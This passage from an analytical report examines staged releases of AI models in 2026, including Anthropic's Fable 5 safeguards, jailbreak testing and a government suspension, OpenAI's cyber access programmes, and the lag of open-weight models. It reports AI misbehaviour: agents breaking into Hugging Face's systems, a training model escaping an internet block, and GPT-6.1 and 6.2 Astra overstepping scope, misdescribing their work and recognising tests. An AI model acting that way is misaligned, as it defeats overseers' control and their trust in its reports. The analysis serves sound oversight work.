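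The safeguards were probably nearly finished on 2 June, since a week of deployment could hardly have settled the question. Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch. But the company had not said in advance what result would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell what made the difference.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation. When they detect one, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to Glasswing partners.

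Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no "universal jailbreak" in more than 1,000 hours of testing. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works for a wide range of harmful requests instead of a single task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make finding one so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they succeeded.

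Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers. This should help it detect more attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. Customers lose some privacy, though Anthropic says it will not train models on the data and will log every time an employee looks at it.

Anthropic also said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure indicates how often the safeguards may have inconvenienced users, but it doesn't measure misuse, since nearly all of the sessions that triggered them may have been harmless.

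### Why Fable 5 went offline

Fable 5 was available to users for three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, a legal restriction normally used to keep sensitive technology out of other countries. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

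The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company called the flaws minor and argued that no developer could release a new model under this standard. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

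Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The controls lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduces, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

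Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a fragile truce. The two sides had already fallen out over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its software unconditionally. That dispute gives some reason to doubt that the order was a purely technical judgement, but it doesn't prove that other motives were involved.

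Anthropic's main defence was that jailbreaking Fable 5 gave attackers nothing dangerous that they couldn't get from weaker models. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. This is a strong argument, but Anthropic chose the tests and had an interest in making the argument. The government has not explained its own reasoning in comparable detail.

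The episode had mixed results as a test of iterative deployment. It showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from a huge number of people within hours, and it led to a better safeguard against one technique. But the government forced the withdrawal, and the evidence came from researchers testing the safeguards, so the public stage had revealed no actual misuse. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm.

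The government and Anthropic had reached opposite conclusions about how serious the finding was. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Developers could eventually use such a scale to decide when to roll back a release, but Anthropic has so far tied only the most severe class to an immediate response.

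### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI gave access to many more people than Anthropic did. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals in security work, while a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

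In April OpenAI began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It added tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence. People in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to help analyse programs whose source code is unavailable. OpenAI gave it first to a smaller group of vetted companies and researchers.

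Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who gets to use them. OpenAI's reason was partly fairness. It says in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". For example, a small hospital's only security engineer could apply to OpenAI, though she would have had little hope of joining Glasswing in April.

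An identity check establishes who someone is, which is only loosely related to what they intend, so a dishonest employee of a security company would pass it. The check makes a ban harder to evade, but it may also put off the people OpenAI would learn most from.

OpenAI also warned that it might restrict its permissive models where it could not see how people used them, such as when it had agreed not to store a customer's data or when people reached the models through another company's platform. Such restrictions would protect its detection rate, much as Anthropic's 30-day rule does.

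In its April announcement, OpenAI names iterative deployment as one of three principles and says it learns most by "putting these systems into the world carefully". The announcement gives no example of misuse revealed in the programme's first two months, and no number of rejected applicants or banned accounts. The main result it reports is that Codex Security, an OpenAI code-scanning tool, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws.

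### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI later built a model it considered too capable to handle this way from the start. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at that level.

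OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on expert tests in which Astra attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI did not need to deploy Astra to learn what the model could do.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. Some of the delay had little to do with misuse. In a July incident that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to secure its own infrastructure. The incident involved models taking unwanted actions, as did the failures of the long-running model OpenAI had paused earlier.

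To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In the company's own tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by almost four-fifths. These figures cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers and looks for abuse afterwards, so fewer requests should succeed in practice, but it gave no figure for all these safeguards combined. Attackers will also try methods that were not in OpenAI's tests.

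OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk and monitors them across multiple conversations. This is a sensible response to people who split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, but it depends on OpenAI identifying the right accounts, and the company published no figures on how often it does.

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to hinder some legitimate work at first and planned to adjust them. It could learn from the general release how attackers respond to the safeguards, and from the testers what defenders need.

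### How the approaches compare

| Release | Users | Checks on users | Monitoring | Stated basis for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Anthropic selects them; security requirements for those added in June | All traffic kept for 30 days from Mythos 5 onwards | Work with partners and the US government |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | The public | No special check for cyber work | Classifiers; all traffic kept for 30 days | Anthropic's judgement that the safeguards were robust |
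| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams | Identity check, and more proof for higher tiers | Possible limits on use OpenAI can't see | Verification and signs of trustworthiness |
| Astra's advanced cyber functions (OpenAI) | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue | OpenAI admits the testers first | Classifiers; broader monitoring of high-risk users | No specific condition announced |

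The two companies' approaches to access were very different at first but have become more similar. OpenAI had objected to choosing defenders centrally, but it first offered Astra's advanced functions to a small group. Anthropic moved towards applications and tiers. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion of its Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October, the company divided the programme into three tiers and said it would move Glasswing's members into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that vetted defenders and life scientists can also apply for a later version of the model.

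Neither company made wider access depend on a number, such as a rate of misuse or a share of flaws repaired. A numerical target would have been useful even for the head start. Fable 5 launched only 18 days after Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, and many of the others were probably still open. The head start would continue only if Fable 5's safeguards kept attackers from using it to find those flaws. Anthropic was now relying on its classifiers, rather than a short list of users, to protect unpatched software.

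Most of the specific safeguard improvements the companies describe came from testing. Anthropic's new classifier was a response to Amazon's researchers, and OpenAI says automated red teaming found jailbreaks that the company then blocked in GPT-5.6. The companies may have learned more from real attackers than they are willing to publish, since describing the attacks they caught would also help attackers work out which methods go undetected.

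AI developers could safely publish some of their evidence about misuse. For example, when Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak, it can search the last 30 days of traffic for people who had already used it and check how many of them its monitoring had flagged at the time. This would give a rough detection rate based on real misuse, which Anthropic could report without describing the technique. The rate would still exclude anyone who had used the jailbreak more than 30 days earlier, and any jailbreak that nobody had reported.

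## Competing releases and open-weight models

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but it could not switch off other companies' models. A staged release helps a developer learn about and limit misuse only while people who want the capability cannot get it elsewhere.

### What a rival release changes

A competitor's release can undermine a staged release in three ways. People who want to misuse AI may move to a system that nobody monitors, the developer of the staged model prevents less harm by delaying wider access, and that developer has a commercial reason to rush through its remaining stages.

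Suppose 1,000 people are misusing a hosted model and the developer notices 30% of them. If 800 of them then switch to a new open-weight model of similar quality, the developer will notice 60 cases instead of 300. It could easily credit its own filters for the drop, even though just as many people are misusing AI as before. The 200 who stay are also unrepresentative. They are probably the ones who can't set up a model on their own computers, while the more skilled and cautious people leave first.

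A rival's model can justify releasing a system that would otherwise be withheld, but only if it would supply a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. In the earlier worked example, a system with a benefit of 1 and a 10% chance of doing harm of 20 was worth −1 if released at once. If a rival's model would cause 60% of that harm anyway, the release adds harm of only 8 and is worth 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.2. But honest users can switch to the rival's model too. If it also supplies 60% of the benefit, the release is worth 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the developer should still withhold the system. An unmonitored model may well supply more of the harm than of the benefit. Even then, two developers who each assume that the other will release may both release a system that neither would have released alone.

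Commercial pressure is the hardest of these effects to measure, because developers rarely admit that a competitor made them hurry.

### The copies of GPT-2

OpenAI knew in February 2019 that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped that withholding the full model would initially limit who did so. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, though nobody had yet published a full-size model.

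Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced he would publish his copy on 1 July, and invited anyone who disagreed to talk him out of it. After talking to researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, he kept it private. He still stood by most of his original arguments, but now thought researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model.

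His copy was also much worse than he had believed. In *Addendum*, he reports that it scored 109.47 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-2 scored 8.63, and lower is better. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had already published. Withholding it therefore did little to protect the public, though he thought its flaws would be easy to fix.

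A group at Brown University published a working copy of GPT-2 between OpenAI's August and November releases. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and said that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could reproduce many of GPT-2's results. They argued that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

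The Brown students adapted much of their code from Grover, a text generator made by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Grover's developers had chosen a staged release like OpenAI's, but the students' use of Grover's code still shortened OpenAI's lead.

OpenAI thus had a lead of six to nine months over a published copy. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, accepted that "security through obscurity" could no longer work, because OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version, and motivated people could build the rest. The copies did little damage to OpenAI's evidence, since it was reading public forums and had no usage data to lose. They also don't seem to have hurried OpenAI, which kept to its planned stages after larger models had appeared. The copies mainly weakened prevention, since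 anyone who wanted a model like the full GPT-2 could get one before OpenAI released it.

### The leak of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days into its hosted stage. Stability AI published the weights itself in August 2022, so it can only have lost a short period of monitoring to the leak.

The company might not have learned much from that period. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, the company did not report testing for sexual images of real people during the beta, and anyone who downloaded the model could easily disable its filter for sexual content. Early misuse of this kind mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach the model a particular face from three to five photographs, which put anyone with a social media account at risk. The company would have seen this risk during a hosted stage only if that stage had lasted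 past September and had let customers fine-tune the model.

Stable Diffusion also shortened OpenAI's lead. OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and opened it to everyone in September, so a roughly comparable open-weight model appeared about four months into a five-month staged release. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports no known evidence that anyone succeeded in using DALL·E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale, whereas versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for it. After August 2022, even a complete absence of misuse on DALL·E 2 would have been very little evidence of how people were using image generators in general.

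OpenAI announced in July that it would invite a million people, so the September opening may not have been a response to commercial pressure, even though it came a month after Stable Diffusion's release.

### How long the lead is now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index and measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, had come out five months before. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so comparisons between any two models are rough.

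In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short cyber tasks that ranged from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber work at the time. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore slightly understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks, although AISI considers these results weaker evidence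 than those from the short tasks.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Cyber capability | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

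The latest figure is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the table doesn't establish that the cyber gap has grown again since July. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but found it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

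It is uncertain whether the gap will stay this short. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jump in cyber capability from models like Mythos Preview. Its estimate also doesn't apply to other dangerous subjects, such as biology.

If a staged release lasts nine months, as GPT-2's did, and the developer's lead over open-weight models is four months, comparable open-weight models will exist for the last five months of the release. With a seven-month lead, they will exist for the last two. The developer also has to finish acting on what it learns before its lead runs out. If a developer with a four-month lead discovers a new kind of fraud in the third month and needs two months to build and test a safeguard, the safeguard will arrive a month after fraudsters could have moved to another model.

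Rivals keep working while a developer tests its model in private, so the developer's lead also shrinks before the first stage of release. OpenAI, for example, had lost its lead in voice cloning before its first stage began, because ElevenLabs had already launched its tool.

The alternatives are also cheap, and their refusals do little to prevent misuse. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's short tasks, but a few retries were enough to get past the refusals. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

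### Open-weight video generators

*Video Deepfake Abuse* provides some of the best evidence on what people do with models that no developer monitors. The researchers searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025 and found ten model families. They then counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums (three devoted to sexual content), Civitai (a website where people share fine-tuned models), and an archive of Civitai's models.

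The study divided each model family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 suggests that people favour that family for sexual content.

| Model family | Share of ordinary Reddit results | Share of sexual Reddit results | Ratio on Reddit | Ratio for models on Civitai and the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% | 40.1% | 2.54 | 1.50 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 1.90 | 0.89 |
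| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 0.04 | 2.33 |

Wan and Stable Video Diffusion made up over 85% of the sexual results on Reddit. The researchers conclude that people use all four model families in the table disproportionately for sexual content, but the evidence is much stronger for Wan than for the others. Wan's ratio was above 1 in every comparison, including 1.04 for finished videos on Civitai. HunyuanVideo's ratio was above 1 only for those videos, and LTX-Video's only for fine-tuned models.

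These figures measure interest in sexual content, which the researchers use as a stand-in for abuse. Much of that content may show fictional people or consenting adults. Because the study counts search results, it also can't estimate how many people are misusing any of the models.

The researchers also read the technical reports and licences of all ten families for signs of safeguards against sexual deepfakes, and wrote to the developers. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, and their reply was brief.

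| Safeguard | Families whose developers reported it |
|---|---|
| Staged deployment | None |
| Training that suppresses sexual content or resists later tampering | None |
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 (Wan and CogVideoX) |
| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | 2 (CogVideoX and Cosmos) |
| A licence that forbids non-consensual intimate images | 5 |

The developers of LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1 reported none of these safeguards. Some may have taken precautions without mentioning them in English. But if the table is roughly right, the study had no staged releases of video models to compare with unstaged ones, so it can't establish how much a hosted period would have reduced the misuse. The researchers still make a reasonable case for one. They point out that fine-tuned versions account for much of the abuse. A developer that first offered fine-tuning on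 its own servers could see what customers tried to teach the model and remove the relevant abilities before publishing the weights.

Filtering the training data provides better evidence that a company's choices matter. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web data that included pornography, then filtered out adult content for version 2, released in November 2022. The researchers searched Civitai for images under three sexual terms and found more than 179,000 results for the first versions, 128 for version 2, and over 300,000 for SDXL, which followed in July 2023. Version 2 may have been less popular, but it also had fewer sexual fine-tuned models relative to ordinary ones, with 20 for every 100, compared with 49 for the first versions and 69 for SDXL.

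The researchers call this a success for filtering, and filtering probably did make version 2 much less useful for abuse. Total abuse may not have fallen, though, because the first versions were still available to download. Users wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't make sexual images, which suggests that misusers moved to an older model from the same company. After users complained, Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual content for SDXL. It published no details about this, so the researchers infer it partly from how people used the model. If they are right, competition from an unfiltered alternative led the company to give up a safeguard that worked.

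Websites that distribute models can also reduce misuse, with similar limits. In May 2025, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, under pressure from new laws and payment companies. Users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

For comparison, the study included Grok's video generator, which ran only on xAI's servers. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussion on the Reddit forums, with a ratio of 0.58. The researchers collected this data in November 2025, a month before the mass misuse of Grok's image editing, so these figures don't show that hosting alone had kept Grok under control.

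### What safety policies say about rivals

Some developers' safety policies address competitors' releases. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

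The provision makes sense if strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's system is comparable and whether the conditions are met. If several developers adopted similar provisions, each could loosen its safeguards a little in response to another, and all could gradually approach the standards of the least careful developer. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective would slow this but not prevent it.

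Anthropic pledged in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if a rival is about to build the same thing, a developer that pauses alone may prevent little harm and leave a less careful company with the most capable models. But when two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause under such a rule. The rule therefore requires the least of developers when competition is closest, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners.

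Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public less than two months after the change, which fits the new policy if the company believed it was well ahead. The model's lead over other closed models may have been brief. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had measured, and GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. But a closed rival is less of a problem than an open-weight one, because OpenAI could also monitor and ban its users.

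### What a short lead can still achieve

Lead time helps defenders even if the developer learns nothing about misuse. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards. Open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so a four-month lead is enough time to fix many of them.

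But the people who use the software also have to install the repairs, and the repairs can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Open-weight models also help defenders. According to the same article, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

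A developer that holds back can also prevent some misuse after competitors catch up, because many people won't go to the trouble of finding an alternative. *Video Deepfake Abuse* compares this to piracy. Pirated films are always available somewhere, yet one study it cites found that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The paper predicts that friction will work particularly well against sexual deepfakes, since many of the culprits are teenagers with little technical skill. This is a good argument against the claim that safeguards are pointless once one unsafe model exists, but it is much weaker for cyberattacks by organised criminals, who have the resources to download a model and learn how to run it.

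A leading developer might also lengthen everyone's lead by persuading others to follow its example. This happened to some extent after GPT-2. The makers of Grover followed the example, Hugging Face held back some of its own language models, and AI21 said it had built a public demonstration on a model no larger than those already available. Leahy's decision to withhold his copy came from the same discussion. But a single group can end a lead by publishing, as the Brown group did.

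Six years later, none of the ten popular families of open-weight video models had a reported staged release. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that staging may be harder for small developers and academics, who may lack the money to run a hosted service before releasing the weights. Governments could require staging where developers don't follow the example of others, but they have so far paid more attention to closed models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks did not cover open-weight models as of August 2026.

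## Whether staged plans have ever stopped a release

A developer may have set a launch date and promised the product to customers before it opens the first stage of a release. It then has strong reasons to go ahead whatever its early users do. This is the basis for the charge that stages merely justify releases developers have already decided on. If the charge is true, the argument for iterative deployment fails at its fifth premise, that a developer would change or stop a release if the evidence warranted it.

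### What would count

A case directly supports this premise if one stage produced evidence of misuse and that evidence led the developer to cancel, delay or change the next stage.

Releases also stop for other reasons. A developer may stop a release after a bad laboratory test, but it could have run that test without giving anyone access, so the stop is not evidence for the value of learning from real use. Stops caused by a government order, an accident elsewhere or a shortage of processors are even less relevant. All these stops show that a developer can hold back a product, but not that it would do so because of what its early users did.

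The table applies this test to 17 releases.

| Release | Planned next stage | Outcome | Cause of any stop or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Larger versions | Opened | None |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Access beyond the private beta | Opened, with new rules and detection | Misuse by customers |
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | A million users, then everyone | Opened, with stronger filters | Partly images that early users flagged |
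| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Downloadable weights | Opened | None, though a leak came first |
| Microsoft Designer (2022) | Access without a waiting list | Opened | None known |
| Sora (2024) | Paying subscribers | Opened | A protest cut short the artists' access |
| Photos of people in Sora (2024) | All users | Opened by March 2026; Sora closed in April | Commercial, for the closure |
| Grok's image tools (2024) | Editing in more places | Opened, then restricted | Mass misuse after the last step |
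| Seedance 2.0 (2026) | CapCut | Opened, with a block on real faces | An honest user's discovery, and perhaps complaints from studios |
| Project Glasswing (2026) | More organisations | Opened | The White House may have delayed it |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | All customers | Opened, with changes | Tests by government officials |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (2026) | Thousands of users | Opened | None known |
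| Voice Engine (2024) | Wide release | Withheld; a service for vetted customers by October 2026 | Misuse that OpenAI expected |
| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | Continued internal use | Paused, then restored | The model's own actions |
| Fable 5 (2026) | None, because it was already public | Offline for 19 days | A government order after outside tests |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | First public release | Delayed by several weeks | Capability tests and a security incident |
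| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Public release in October | Cancelled | Internal tests |

In each of the first twelve rows, the developer opened the planned stage. None of these developers is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a stage because of misuse in an earlier one.

Two of the twelve might be exceptions. The White House objected to the expansion of Glasswing about a week after news broke that outsiders had gained access to the model, which may have delayed Anthropic by some weeks. OpenAI let a few testers upload pictures of people to the first Sora, then launched Sora 2 with a ban on uploading photorealistic images of people. If that pilot went badly, the ban would count as a delay caused by misuse, but OpenAI has not published the results.

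Developers have changed safeguards more often than they have stopped releases. The clearest example is GPT-3, for which OpenAI rebuilt its detection to target the spam and other abuse it was seeing. xAI's handling of Grok is the clearest failure, because the company made image editing easier after the misuse of May 2025.

The last five rows show that developers sometimes hold a model back, either by choice or because they have to. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the growing concern to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to early evidence of what Astra could do. Neither was misuse by a customer. The internal pause that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 comes closest to the pattern supporters describe, but it was a response to the model's own behaviour.

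### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. The model was supposed to do complex tasks with less human help than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in early September. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it had dropped the plan.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it inaccurately described its own actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in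 two unnamed safety evaluations.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission and relied on external tools when it was unsafe to do so. But it had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off, and these results may be connected, since a model that has learned not to give up is presumably also more likely to push past a restriction.

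The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch date for safety, since it had a flagship product ready, a conference the next day and a close rival in Anthropic. However, the reported cause was internal testing, which found faults in how the model behaved. OpenAI cancelled the release before the public could misuse the model, so the case does not directly support the claim that staged releases reveal misuse and developers act on it.

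OpenAI was also under unusual pressure when it made the decision. On 20 September, another of its models, still in training, had got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The incident did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI had just disclosed it, and a second embarrassment would have been very damaging. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the same test results would have stopped the model without this pressure.

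OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that the new model went straight to several groups of paying ChatGPT customers and to developers through the API. OpenAI staged only the most sensitive part of the release, planning to give a small, separately approved group versions that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests.

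OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That sounds close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1, though it may be much milder. OpenAI did not say in September what score would have been good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard.

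GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. If he is right, decisions based mainly on internal tests will become less reliable, making evidence from limited real use more valuable.

### What twelve completed releases prove

The twelve releases that went ahead are evidence against the fifth premise. Suppose that a working gate, meaning a decision about whether to open the next stage, would stop one staged release in ten because of misuse. The chance that it would let twelve through in a row is 0.9¹², or about 28%. For a gate that never stops anything, the chance is 100%. The record therefore favours the gate that never stops anything by 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.5 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now be about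 78% confident that the gate never stops anything.

(The calculation leaves out the other five releases because something else held them back, so misuse during a stage had no chance to.)

The answer depends heavily on the guess of one in ten.

| Share of releases a working gate would stop | Chance of twelve passes in a row | Odds in favour of a gate that never stops anything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 3% | 32 to 1 |
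| 1 in 10 | 28% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 20 | 54% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 1 in 50 | 78% | 1.3 to 1 |

The true share of stops is probably low, because developers may stage only the models they expect to pass. If they have already held back the most dangerous models after internal tests, a working gate will rarely stop the rest. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public gate, and there may soon be others. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some of their unreleased models might never reach the public, though neither company had announced a general halt. If a working gate stops one release in 50, twelve passes are almost no evidence of whether the gate works.

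A developer can also respond to misuse without stopping a release. If early users find a way to make fraudulent letters and the developer fixes its filter in a week, it may learn what it needed to and still open the next stage on time. Anyone judging the gate by the number of releases it stopped would wrongly count this as a failure.

The twelve cases are not independent either. OpenAI ran seven of them, so they are better evidence about one company's habits than about developers in general. Even if the cases were independent and one release in ten were stopped, it would take 29 passes in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 1 in 20.

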